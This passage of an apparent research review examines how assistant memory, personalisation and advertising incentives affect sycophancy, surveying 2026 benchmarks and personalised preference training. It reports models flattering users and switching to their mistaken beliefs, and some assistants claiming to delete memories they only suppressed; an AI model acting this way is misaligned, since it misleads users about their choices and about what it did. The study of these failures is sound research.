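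ChatGPT, the largest assistant, no longer relies on subscriptions alone. OpenAI began testing advertisements in it in the United States on 9 February 2026. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by 21 October they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used them. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. With more than a billion people using ChatGPT each week, that is less than a dollar per user per year. Google may follow. Dosi's *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (2026) reports that a Google DeepMind job listing reveals plans for advertisements in Gemini based on users' conversations.

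ChatGPT shows advertisements below the answer on the free plan and on Go, a paid plan, but not on the more expensive plans. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how the system chooses them. The system turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find possible matches. A language model suggests candidates, other components check their relevance and likely engagement, and an auction determines placement and price. These components are separate from the model that writes the answer.

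ChatGPT's advertising system is a recommender system, so findings about targeted advertising apply to it more directly than to ChatGPT's answers. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system can also draw on memories and past chats if a user has switched on both memory and personalised advertisements. But Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* reports that the system does not yet use memory. The two accounts may describe different regions, because OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

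More conversations give OpenAI more places to show advertisements, so it has an incentive to prolong use, although it says that it does not optimise for time spent and that advertisements do not influence answers. Free users can remove the advertisements only by accepting fewer messages or paying. The incentive is weaker for politics and mental health, the subjects that matter most here, because OpenAI does not place advertisements near those conversations. They bring in no advertising money directly, though they may bring users back for something else.

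Subscriptions create a different incentive, because the company gains from renewals rather than hours of use. A flat fee brings in no more money when a subscriber sends more messages, and each message uses computing power that the company must pay for. Bogen points out that language models are fairly interchangeable, which makes it easy to switch to a better one. Switching is harder once an assistant has two years of a customer's history. Memory can therefore create material dependence under either revenue model, even if the company doesn't try to make the product absorbing.

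### One model's defaults and many uses

A social media feed contains posts by many people who disagree with each other, whereas an assistant's answers all come from one model, and the emphasis and tone it learned in training reach everyone who uses it. Matthews therefore distinguishes, in *Pro-social media*, between diverging technologies, which give people different pictures of the world, and converging ones, which bring those pictures closer together. His modern example of a diverging technology is social media.

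Convergence has its own dangers. Vox's *AI could reverse social media’s worst consequence* (2026) notes that on a given evening in the 1960s, about 90% of American viewers watched a newscast from one of three networks. This encouraged agreement about basic facts, but it also helped the government to wage a war on false pretences. If a widely used model has a mistaken default, many people will get the same mistake.

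Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models was followed by a rise of nearly 70% in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. People can write a neutral essay without holding a neutral opinion, so this does not show that anyone changed their mind. But it suggests that a model's defaults can have the opposite effect to a filter bubble. Personalisation would counteract that effect if it made political answers vary with the user, but not if it changed only their length and tone.

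Assistants also serve more purposes than feeds do. Bogen imagines an assistant that has interpreted someone's blood tests and drafted their professional emails, and asks what would stop it from using all that information when they ask for careers advice, or when their AI agent negotiates with a life insurer. People used to keep such matters apart by taking them to different places. This range of uses also raises concern about dependency, because one product can become part of many routines.

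Most requests to assistants have nothing to do with politics, which may be a reason to worry less about their effect on political opinion. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a paper on AI and the online information ecosystem, predicts that most people will continue to consume little political news. It also predicts that AI will reinforce existing habits rather than transform how people understand politics, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to bring about.

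### Search needs a separate comparison

A search engine returns a list of sources, so the user can see that there are several and open more than one. An assistant usually combines its sources into a single answer. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, argue that this discourages people from looking up and comparing different sources to form their own opinion. If someone asks about the cholesterol levels in a blood test, a search engine links to general pages about cholesterol, whereas a language model can offer an initial diagnosis.

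The studies of Google offer limited reassurance about assistants. Hannák's team attributed about one link in ten to personalisation, which left users nine others for comparison. A composed answer offers no such comparison. If personal information changes only the sentence that makes the recommendation, the user still receives different advice. Citations help people who open them, though Sadeddine and colleagues warn that a model may misrepresent the sources it cites.

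A list of search results also lets people pick what they already agree with. In Robertson's data for 2020, the partisan gap was more than twice as wide in the news sites people opened from Google's results as in the news sites Google showed them. An assistant that gave everyone the same answer instead of a list would remove the step where much of this gap appeared, but one that varied its answers with the user's politics could recreate the gap without the user choosing anything.

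Users of language models have some choice of result, although Sadeddine and colleagues write that they have none. Users can rephrase the question, ask for the opposing case or, in Gemini, regenerate the answer without personalisation. But they have to think to do this, whereas a list of search results shows everyone the alternatives.

### Three predictions and their weakest premises

Bogen thinks that adding memory to AI systems could have a more far-reaching impact than social media did. The argument rests on four premises:

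- Personalised feeds and advertising manipulated people and discriminated against them.
- Assistants will collect more intimate information than feeds did.
- Companies will have strong commercial reasons to use it to influence behaviour.
- Users and regulators will have little power to stop them.

When Bogen wrote, it still seemed possible that AI companies would avoid advertising. Advertising has since spread, which supports the premise about commercial pressure. Bogen's team also found that some assistants reported deleting a memory when they had only suppressed it, which gives some support to the premise about control.

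The weakest premise is the historical one. Bogen says video recommendations led users towards increasingly extreme ideas, but the YouTube experiments contradict this for typical viewers since 2019. Bogen's other example, advertising systems that withheld information about housing from some groups, does not depend on anyone's opinions changing. The argument is therefore stronger as a warning about privacy, discrimination and lock-in than as a prediction of polarisation.

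Li and colleagues make a more cautious case. They describe a loop in which a system observes a person, infers something, adapts its output and observes the response. They expect assistants to tighten this loop because assistants write their own answers, interpret what people mean, can remember it between sessions and work across many areas of life. They call this a hypothesis and say that nobody has demonstrated a difference in the size of the effects.

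Their account of the features is sound, but their premise that a tighter loop would tend to amplify a person's existing tendencies is doubtful, because it could also correct mistakes sooner. A user can tell an assistant "you've misunderstood, I don't want reassurance" and get a different reply at once, whereas a feed may need many clicks to adjust. Li and colleagues allow for this when they ask whether feedback will correct, maintain or amplify a pattern.

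The philosopher Dan Williams predicts nearly the opposite of what Bogen fears. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes Williams's view that social media shifted power from experts to the public, and that language models are "a technocratising force" that shifts influence back to them. According to the abstract of Williams (2025), *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy*, social media's main effect came less from ranking algorithms than from removing the gatekeepers of older media, which made existing popular beliefs visible and normal.

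AI Productivity's *LLMs May Push Public Opinion Back Toward Expert Consensus* summarises the premises that language models can apply wide knowledge to a very specific question, that they answer without condescension, and that their training brings them close to expert consensus. Another premise is that companies have a commercial reason to keep models accurate, because people of all political views need reliable information and obvious bias damages a company's reputation. Williams acknowledges that models make things up and flatter users, but thinks they need only be better than the realistic alternative, a feed that ranks posts for engagement.

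The weakest premise is that the model will keep giving expert opinion to users who dislike that opinion. AI Productivity objects that current models often shift their position when users push back. Personalisation adds to the doubt because an assistant with a record of a user's views could adjust its answer before the user objects. Customers may also pay for accuracy on tax law but agreement on politics. Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) notes that an analysis of American survey data gives some support to Williams's view. As a counterpoint, it cites an article on "AI psychosis", a label for cases in which chatbots appear to reinforce a person's delusions.

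Bogen and Williams both base their arguments on social media, but they reach opposite conclusions because they disagree about what social media did and what assistants will do. A reader can reject Bogen's account of social media without accepting Williams's prediction about assistants.

### A worked example: filter bubbles

The claim that assistants will create filter bubbles as feeds did rests on at least four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true. The table shows how well the evidence supports each premise for feeds and whether researchers have tested it for assistants.

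| Premise | Feeds | Assistants |
|---|---|---|
| The system adapts to signs of a person's views | Supported: YouTube's suggestions changed with a bot's viewing history | Tested in part: ChatGPT's saved memories include some beliefs, but Claude leaves politics out by default |
| The adaptation favours the person's own side | Contradicted on YouTube for heavy far-right viewers and on X for Democrats; weakly supported on Facebook | Tested, by audits that compare answers to different users |
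| The person then sees little else | Contradicted for the median Facebook user; supported for about one in five | Open: depends on how much of a person's information comes through the assistant |
| The narrow range makes views more extreme or more certain | Unsupported: reducing like-minded content for three months changed none of eight attitudes | Tested, but over shorter periods than the fear concerns |

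The words "as feeds did" are the weakest part of the claim. Many of the effects attributed to feeds have not appeared in the research, and Platformer's *Three social media narratives we can probably retire* includes filter bubbles among the narratives that a review of the evidence gives people reason to drop. Relying on the comparison therefore adds weak evidence about feeds to the uncertainty about assistants.

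A chain of premises is also less likely to hold than any single link. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the four had a 70% chance of being true of assistants and that the chances were independent. The probability that all four were true would be:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24

If the premises were independent, someone who found each one plausible should still think the conclusion more likely false than true. In practice they are probably related, since an assistant that stores people's politics is more likely to lean towards their views, and this would raise the probability that all the premises are true.

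Assistants might still favour a user's own side even though YouTube's recommendations did not, because preference fine-tuning can reward agreement and YouTube's ranking worked differently. The three-step claim about opinion reinforcement is easier to judge without the comparison to feeds, and evidence about Facebook cannot settle it in either direction.

### Is a human adviser a better comparison?

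In matters of dependency, an assistant is more like an accountant, doctor or well-informed friend than a social media feed. Such an adviser listens to one person's account of a problem, remembers earlier conversations and answers the particular case, and the client often cannot check the advice. This comparison raises more useful questions, such as whether the adviser admits uncertainty, gains from agreeing with the client or encourages the client to manage alone. It also shows that reliance can be sensible, since few people think a patient should stop trusting a good doctor.

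The comparison fails first because human advisers are harder to consult repeatedly than assistants. Advisers charge by the hour, go home in the evening and lose patience with repeated calls about the same decision. These limits are inconvenient, but they push people to decide for themselves or ask someone else. The woman with the café plan would probably also have to convince a bank, which could refuse to lend. An assistant can tell her that the plan is bad, but it can't refuse her a loan, and she can ask again the next day in more hopeful terms.

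Human advisers also know less than assistants do about the rest of a client's life. A doctor does not usually see a patient's bank statements or messages to an ex-husband. Professions have rules about confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and a doctor who breaks them can lose the right to practise. Responsibility is less clear for language models. Sadeddine and colleagues note that providers' terms of service place it on users, and the researchers expect courts to take years to decide who is liable for what.

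Assistants compare well in other respects. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site, reports Williams's view that language models can answer sceptical questions patiently and give expert opinion without making people feel talked down to. Someone too embarrassed to ask a doctor a basic question may ask an assistant.

The largest difference between a human adviser and an assistant is scale. An accountant who always underestimates the risk of opening a restaurant misleads a few dozen clients, and other accountants make different mistakes. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users. If an update made it slightly too encouraging about such plans, it could mislead people in many countries in the same week, and each of them would see only the encouragement for their own plan.

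## Measuring whether memory makes an assistant more agreeable

People who fear opinion reinforcement assume that an assistant agrees with users more readily once it has information about them. Researchers can test this with an audit in which they ask a model the same question many times and vary only the personal information supplied with it.

### The basic test

Suppose a student stayed at home to play video games instead of going to a friend's concert, and asks an assistant, "Was I wrong?" Most people would say yes. To find out whether memory changes the reply, researchers collect answers under four conditions:

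| Text before the question | What it helps to isolate |
|---|---|
| None | The model's ordinary tendency to agree |
| A long conversation unrelated to the user | Compared with no text, the effect of extra text alone |
| The user's real chat history | Compared with unrelated text, the effect of information about this user |
| A memory summary of that history | Compared with the full history, the effect of selecting and rewording it |

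The comparisons measure the effect of memory only if nothing else changes. For example, if the memory summary comes with an instruction to personalise the answer, the instruction rather than the memory may cause the agreement.

To score replies to multiple-choice questions, researchers can count how often the model switches to the user's wrong answer. Advice has no answer key, so they usually ask another language model to judge it, and these judges have biases. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of wordiness followed answer length much more closely than human ratings did (a correlation of 0.87 against 0.44). Using several judges does not remove a bias that they share. The examples in a judge's instructions can also bias its scores. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), a judge that had seen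 mostly accepted answers became far more lenient than people were, which inflated accuracy on one test by 26.8 percentage points.

The choice of judge can greatly change the measured rate of sycophancy. In *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026) had three judges score the same answers and found that sycophancy rates differed by up to 45 points in the least certain cases. Comparing answers with and without memory under the same judge is therefore more informative than reporting a single rate, provided that memory does not also change something irrelevant that affects the judge's scores, such as answer length.

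### Two weeks of students' conversations

Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, ran all four conditions with real chat histories. They asked 38 students at American colleges to use the study's chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT 4.1 Mini, for anything they would normally ask an AI model. Over about two weeks, each student sent between 14 and 277 queries, with an average of 90.

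The researchers based the test questions on ten posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Forum users had decided that all ten posters were in the wrong. The researchers rewrote the posts so that any of the students might plausibly have sent them, then gave them to five models. GPT-4o graded the replies and counted one as sycophantic only if it gave no hint that the user had done anything wrong.

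| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full chat history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | Not significant |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

Gemini 2.5 Pro sided with the user in about three quarters of cases with a memory profile, compared with under a third without one.

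Unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user also raised agreement, by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout, 9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 in GPT 4.1 Mini. The students' real histories raised it by about the same amount in Gemini and GPT 4.1 Mini, so most of the effect of a full history on these two models may have nothing to do with the user.

The much larger effect of memory profiles is harder to interpret, because the profiles came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They did not test the instruction without a profile, so the 45 points are the combined effect of the instruction and the profile.

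Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain the large increases. GPT-4o agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 81.5% of a sample of 300 replies. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions and in every condition, they would make a real increase look smaller. A true increase of 30 points, for instance, would appear as:

30 × (1 − 2 × 0.185) ≈ 19 points

The sample limits the conclusions more. The team generated three replies per student to each question, giving over 1,000 replies per model in most conditions, but all of these come from 38 students and ten scenarios. The students were regular users of language models, and the researchers left out romantic conflicts such as infidelity. Two weeks in one continuous chat may also differ from years of separate chats. Neither gender nor political views significantly changed the effect, though a sample this small could easily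 miss a difference. The Llama results are the least reliable, because that model produced gibberish with 38% of the students' histories and the team had to exclude them.

All five models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones. GPT 5.1, the most recent of the five, did not become more agreeable when given a memory profile, though it sided with the user in 41% of cases without one. But tests of later models have found that the problem persists.

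### Did the answers match the students' politics?

Jain and colleagues also tested whether a student's chat history changed how two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini, explained politics. The models described one policy that the American government could adopt on each of ten topics, such as immigration or taxes. Students saw one answer that drew on their chat history and one that did not, and rated how closely each matched their own views from 1 to 4. Neither answer used a memory profile.

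Having the history made no significant difference on average. The researchers then asked each model to guess the students' politics from their histories. The students rated Claude's guesses at least somewhat accurate in 45% of cases and GPT 4.1 Mini's in 71%. Answers were closer to a student's views when the guess was more accurate. The difference between no guess and a very accurate one was about 0.4 points on the four-point scale for Claude and 0.24 for GPT 4.1 Mini.

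The students had not filled in a political profile for the chatbot, so the models inferred many of their views from ordinary conversations alone. But the link between accurate guesses and answers closer to the students' views is only a correlation. A model may guess most accurately when people already agree with its usual answers, and the published analysis does not adjust for how those students rated the answers without context.

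Students gave the two answers different ratings in 48% of pairs. Personal history may not have caused all of these political differences, because a model can give two noticeably different answers to the same question even with no history.

### Why a memory can be worse than the whole conversation

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, offer an explanation for why a short memory might produce more agreement than the conversation it came from. Their benchmark, MIST, uses short artificial conversations in which a user expresses a mistaken belief about science, medicine or a moral dilemma. The model then has to answer a multiple-choice question on the subject. It receives either the whole conversation or the notes that one of three commercial memory systems extracted from it. No judge is needed, because the score is:

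sycophancy = correct answers that switch to the user's mistake ÷ all answers that were correct without context

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced these results:

| Context | Science and medicine | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | 1.1% | 5.7% |
| Notes from Zep | 3.7% | 18.1% |
| Notes from MemOS | 2.6% | 34.3% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 3.5% | 41.2% |

On the moral dilemmas, which had two possible answers, Mem0's notes reduced the model's accuracy from 95% to 56%, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing. Sycophancy in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 1.6% with the full conversation to 40.2% with Mem0.

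The memory systems mostly extract what the user said and discard the assistant's replies. Suppose the woman who wants to open a café writes that it will break even within three months, and the assistant explains why that is unlikely. The full conversation contains both her forecast and the objection, but a note such as "User expects the café to break even in three months" contains only the forecast. A model that reads the note later may treat the forecast as information.

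Bensal and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the conversations. When the assistant criticised the user's moral view instead of supporting it, sycophancy fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep, but only from 43.7% to 42.1% with Mem0, which had evidently not kept the criticism. When the user accepted the correction, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%, because the user had now expressed the change of mind in their own words. Memory could also improve answers. When users held correct beliefs, the memory systems' notes led models to correct about 87% of their mistakes on moral questions with Mem0 and MemOS, and around 40% on science.

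Compression alone does not seem to be the problem. When the researchers replaced Mem0's notes with prose summaries of similar length that recorded what both speakers had said, sycophancy on the moral questions fell from 41.0% to 12.8%, still about twice the rate with the full conversation. The prompt used to introduce the text also matters. The same full conversation produced 12.6% sycophancy with a minimal prompt and 21.4% with the prompt that normally introduces memories, which makes it more likely that the instruction to personalise contributed to Jain's results.

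Giving a model the full history can also increase sycophancy. In *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), giving the small model Qwen3-8B the whole dialogue raised its sycophancy on factual questions from 27.4% to 44.7%. MIST puts a mistaken belief into every conversation, whereas beliefs of any kind appeared in only about 6% of the real ChatGPT memories that Dash and colleagues examined. The MIST figures therefore show what happens when a memory contains a relevant mistake, which may be rare. They also raise the question of whether the running summaries that ChatGPT now uses keep the assistant's corrections.

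### Memory where it isn't needed

*OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tests for three kinds of over-personalisation that result from misusing stored memories: bringing up irrelevant details, agreeing too much, and giving the same personal answer to different questions. Its 1,700 test items include a question about the difference between HTTP and HTTPS, asked when the stored memories are about cooking.

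Adding memory lowered models' overall scores by between 26% and 61%. More than half the items test repetition, so these figures don't mainly reflect sycophancy. But sycophancy did increase, with Qwen3-32B's score for resisting users' factual errors falling from 92.4 out of 100 without memory to 53.6 with Mem0.

Hu and colleagues found that memory systems often retrieved entries even when none was relevant. The models then gave each word of the memories more than twice as much attention as each word of the question. Attention measures how heavily a model weights parts of its input, but a high weight does not prove that the memory caused the answer. The retrieval problem is clearer, because a system that always returns something relies on the model to ignore irrelevant entries.

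Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of profiles and retrieved memories. Their benchmark, PRISK, gave 13 models a profile, retrieved conversations, both or neither. Profiles did more harm, lowering the score on the five-point sycophancy scale by 2.08 points, compared with 0.56 for retrieved memories. The memories may have had less effect partly because the researchers made sure that none contained anything that would answer the question. Adding both did less harm than the sum of their separate effects.

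When the researchers reversed the preference in a profile, 94.8% of the answers they tested switched to the opposite side. The models were therefore responding to the profile's content, at least on questions where the user had a stated preference.

PRISK also measured something closer to a filter bubble, by checking how many useful suggestions a model gave in response to open-ended requests for advice. A language model compiled the list of suggestions that would be useful to a particular person, and human reviewers endorsed about 84% of its choices. GPT-5.4 gave 87% of the listed suggestions without personal information but only 34% with a profile. Personalisation therefore removed many options that would have suited the user, as well as those that would not, although a shorter list can be convenient.

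Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the behaviour they count as a risk may be welcome. Adapting to someone's mood could be useful in a conversation about grief, but not in an answer about tax. Their sycophancy score measures movement towards the user's preferences, so it may count some tailoring that users want as sycophancy.

### Separating the profile from the conversation

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, address that problem by labelling in advance whether each user's claim deserves agreement, so that models are not penalised for agreeing with true claims. They tested 14 models on 3,298 messages from invented users under 13 conditions. Their automated judge matched human decisions on over 90% of the examples used to check it.

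This design separates several things that the earlier comparisons combine:

| Text before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| The user's own profile | +6.97 points |
| Someone else's profile | About zero |
| A long conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 points |
| A long personal conversation, without a profile | +1.70 to +2.55 points |
| The user's profile, followed by the long technical conversation | +2.42 points |
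| The user's profile, followed by a long personal conversation | +3.53 points |

A profile increased agreement only when it described the person asking, so the profile format alone does not cause the effect. Personal conversations, however, made models more agreeable even when they came from another user, perhaps because any social exchange encourages the model to be accommodating. The profile had less influence when a long conversation separated it from the question. A product that inserts a short description of the user right before each question may therefore produce more agreement than one that places the same description earlier.

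Models varied widely around this average. The user's profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. Models were also more likely to agree inappropriately with users who seemed unwilling to hear disagreement. Without any personal context, the rate was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for the most open users.

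An average increase of 7 points is much smaller than the 33 and 45 points that Jain's team found in two models. The studies used different models, questions and definitions of sycophancy, and Jain's team accompanied the profiles with an instruction to personalise. Unrelated text increased agreement in some of Jain's models but slightly reduced it in Meta's study. The unrelated text in Jain's experiment was chat about general facts and writing, whereas Meta's researchers used technical problems, which may have led the models to answer more analytically. Neither study tested that explanation.

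Bhattacharjee and colleagues also looked for causes that arise before personalisation. In three sets of human ratings, they found only a weak preference for validating answers, often where agreement was appropriate. When they trained a small model with judges told to value qualities such as supportiveness, inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher than when the judges were told to value the opposite. They describe the personalisation experiment as a stress test with invented users, so its figures do not estimate how often real assistants flatter people.

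### Remedies and what they cost

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why using less memory is not a sufficient remedy. It reports a median sycophancy failure rate of 97% across 18 models, but that figure does not measure how often models fail in ordinary use. The researchers searched for combinations of memories and questions that made models fail, and counted a failure if at least one of three answers was bad. If the three answers were independent, a model that gave a bad answer half the time would fail 87.5% of such tests.

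PersistBench is more useful for comparing remedies, because it also checks whether a model still uses memories that would help. The table sets its results beside those that Bensal and colleagues obtained with Mem0 on moral questions:

| Remedy | Effect on sycophancy | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the model that memories may be mistaken (Bensal and colleagues) | Falls from 41.0% to 26.5% | Accuracy on a recall test falls from 73.6% to 72.6% |
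| Extract notes from the assistant's replies too (Bensal and colleagues) | Falls from 41.0% to 20.3% | Recall rises to 75.2% |
| Store a prose summary of both sides (Bensal and colleagues) | Falls from 41.0% to 12.8% | Recall rises to 75.7% |
| Insert only memories whose wording closely matches the question (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Failures fall from 88% to 14% | Failures to use helpful memories rise from 20% to 97% |
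| Let another model choose which memories to insert (Pulipaka and colleagues) | Almost no change | Failures to use helpful memories rise from 19% to 27% |

Strict matching comes close to switching memory off. It keeps the user's mistaken beliefs from the model, but also details, such as an allergy or a camera model, that would have improved the answer. Changing what the system stores looks more promising, since it reduced sycophancy without making recall worse. But when Mem0 extracted notes from the assistant's replies, it often recorded the assistant's corrections as the user's own beliefs. The prose summaries had no way to replace old information, so Bensal and colleagues expect them to get worse as a history grows.

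Sharma and colleagues used a second model to label each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user, and to assess what the question needed. The system then kept the memory, removed it or added a warning, for example that it recorded the user's belief and not an established fact. This reduced sycophancy on factual questions in all four small models they tested. With Llama 3.1 8B, overall accuracy was 44.0% with the filter and 13.5% with every memory removed. Some of that difference was inevitable because two of the five types of question required a memory. The filter was much less successful when a memory contradicted evidence in the question, and three of the models still followed the memory at least 80% of the time.

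Asking a model to consider, before answering, whether it needs the personal information reduces irrelevant details more than it reduces sycophancy. In PRISK, this step raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score for avoiding irrelevant details from 15.6 to 91.0 out of 100. GPT-5.4-mini's score for resisting sycophancy rose from 20.3 to 48.0, still far below the 99.5 it achieved without personal information. Hu and colleagues tested five other methods of checking or condensing memories and found that those that improved OP-Bench scores most, by up to 20%, often reduced performance on a recall test, by up to 8.5%.

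### Tests on people's own accounts

Most of these experiments send questions to a model through a developer interface and add a profile or memory that the researchers wrote. The memory features of commercial assistants are not available through this interface, so the results may not match what customers see. Standard tests are even further from ordinary use, because they usually include no information about a user.

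Wang, Ho and Koyejo recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users for *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (2025). The participants pasted 13 questions into their own accounts and returned the answers. For comparison, the researchers put the same questions to the underlying models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, without any user history.

Answers varied more in users' accounts. When asked to recommend five companies, the model included Tesla in 93% of answers without context, but in only 35% of answers from users' accounts. On one medical question with four options, answers from users' accounts covered all four, including some that never appeared in the standard test. The researchers deliberately chose questions that the models already answered inconsistently, so this does not show that personal history makes medical answers unreliable in general.

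The study measured how much recommendations varied, which doesn't show whether the assistant became more agreeable. Some of the variation may also have come from instructions and tools added by the consumer app rather than from memory. But the study shows that a model can pass a test that gives it no context and still behave differently for customers. A developer's finding that a model rarely flatters people may therefore not apply to someone with two years of stored conversations.

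In this study, invented profiles tended to produce even more varied answers than real accounts did, so a test that uses them could exaggerate the effect of personalisation. A better test would ask the same question in the same person's account with personalisation on and off, and repeat it often enough to account for the ordinary variation in the model's answers.

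## Training on one person's ratings, and what ratings miss

Comparing an assistant's answers with personalisation on and off shows how the answers change, but not whether they improve. Developers often judge improvement by which answers users like. OpenAI, for example, tries new versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of answers, and how much they use the product.

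Approval of this kind can be misleading. OpenAI used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward when training its April 2025 ChatGPT update. Its early assessment was that several changes, including better use of memory, had each looked beneficial but may together have made the model sycophantic. Willison (2025) quotes the company's further explanation that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal". Training on each person's own ratings instead might produce a model that suits that person better, or one that is only better at flattering them.

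### How a model learns one person's taste

Suppose the woman with the café plan asks whether to sign the lease and sees two replies, one warning her about the rent and the other praising her courage. She picks the second. Ordinary preference fine-tuning pools her choice with other people's. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the model more likely to produce the chosen replies and less likely to produce the rejected ones. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) shows that pooling amounts to a majority vote, so if seven in ten raters prefer longer summaries, everyone gets them.

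Their alternative, personalised DPO or P-DPO, keeps track of who made each choice:

1. Give each user a vector, a list of numbers that has no meaning at first.
2. Put the vector in front of the user's question, where the model processes it like a few extra words.
3. Adjust the vector and the model together until the model favours the answers that this user chose.
4. Train on the same choices with a generic vector that all users share, so that the model can also answer newcomers.

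In symbols, the training looks for the model π that minimises

L = −average of [ α · log σ(β · m(u)) + (1 − α) · log σ(β · m(u₀)) ]

where

m(u) = log[ π(y₁ | x, u) / π₀(y₁ | x) ] − log[ π(y₂ | x, u) / π₀(y₂ | x) ]

Here x is the question, y₁ the answer the user chose and y₂ the answer they rejected. The user is u, and u₀ is the generic user. The term π(y | x, u) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to question x from user u, and π₀ is the same probability for the model before this training. So m(u) measures how much more strongly the new model favours the chosen answer than the old model did. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The constant β controls how closely the new model stays to the old one. The average is over all the recorded choices. The weight α lies between 0 and 1. Training uses only the individual vectors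 when α is 1 and only the generic one when α is 0, which is close to ordinary DPO.

A person's choices between pairs of answers show what they want more of, but not how much of it they want. Li and colleagues simulated raters who always chose the shorter of two summaries, and the trained model gave those raters empty replies, although the training data contained no empty summaries. Someone who keeps choosing the more encouraging of two answers might similarly get more encouragement than they wanted.

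### Testing the method on the people who supplied the ratings

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested P-DPO with people whose own preferences had been used in the training. In 2023, 1,500 people had rated answers from 21 language models for the PRISM dataset. Two years later, 530 of them returned for the new study. They were born in 52 countries, though nearly half lived in Britain or the United States, and about 60% had a university degree.

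Each participant compared four models without knowing which was which:

- The generic model was Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, with no further training.
- The pooled model was the same one after ordinary DPO on everyone's PRISM ratings.
- The individual model came from P-DPO on those ratings, with α and β both set to 0.5.
- The prompted model had no extra training but received a written description of the participant. For some people this contained only details such as age and employment, and for others it added their stated preferences and a summary by GPT-4o. About half the participants got a larger version of Llama here.

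Participants held four sets of conversations: on anything they liked, on their values, on a controversial subject and on their emotional wellbeing, a category missing from the original dataset. Each time, they typed one opening message, saw four replies side by side and picked a favourite. They then talked to all four models for at least two minutes before ranking and rating them, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription, though they didn't actually pay anything.

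| | Generic | Pooled | Individual | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first choices | 22.0% | 28.5% | 31.8% | 17.7% |
| Rating out of 100, compared with generic | – | +4.33 | +5.78 | −3.61 |
| Weekly price, compared with generic | – | +$0.33 | +$0.43 | −$0.22 |

Both fine-tuned models clearly beat the other two on all four kinds of subject. But training on a person's own ratings added little to training on everyone's. The individual model's rating was only 1.46 points higher than the pooled model's. Ratings had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so that lead corresponds to d ≈ 0.06, compared with d ≈ 0.23 for the individual model's lead over the generic one. In head-to-head rankings, the individual model had an estimated 51% chance of beating the pooled one.

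Kirk and colleagues suggest that people's tastes overlap more than one might expect. The pooled model may also have adapted to people indirectly by learning what kind of answer suits each kind of question, since different people ask about different things. The version of P-DPO they used may also have limited the gain, because it builds each person's vector by mixing ten shared components and cannot represent a taste unlike any such mixture. *Training-Free Personalisation of LLMs*, which used PRISM data but a different technique, also reports a gain from individual tailoring too small to distinguish from sampling error.

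We can't infer much about ChatGPT or Claude from the prompted model's poor result, because they use much larger models and more carefully designed prompts. The prompted model also wrote the shortest replies. Its first reply averaged 262 characters, compared with 306 for the generic model and about 355 for the two fine-tuned models. Every extra 100 characters multiplied the odds that a participant would choose a reply by 1.57. After the researchers adjusted for length, the prompted model was no longer significantly less likely to be people's first choice. The pooled model's advantage in first choices almost vanished too, while the individual model kept a small one. All the models were instructed to answer in about 50 words, and one more sentence can add a lot to a reply that short.

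### What people rewarded

To find out what else had changed, the researchers had GPT-5.4 score the models' side of each conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. The table shows how the two fine-tuned models' scores differed from those of the other two, and how much participants' ratings rose with each trait when length and the other traits stayed the same. The last column multiplies these two figures to estimate roughly how much each trait contributed to the fine-tuned models' appeal.

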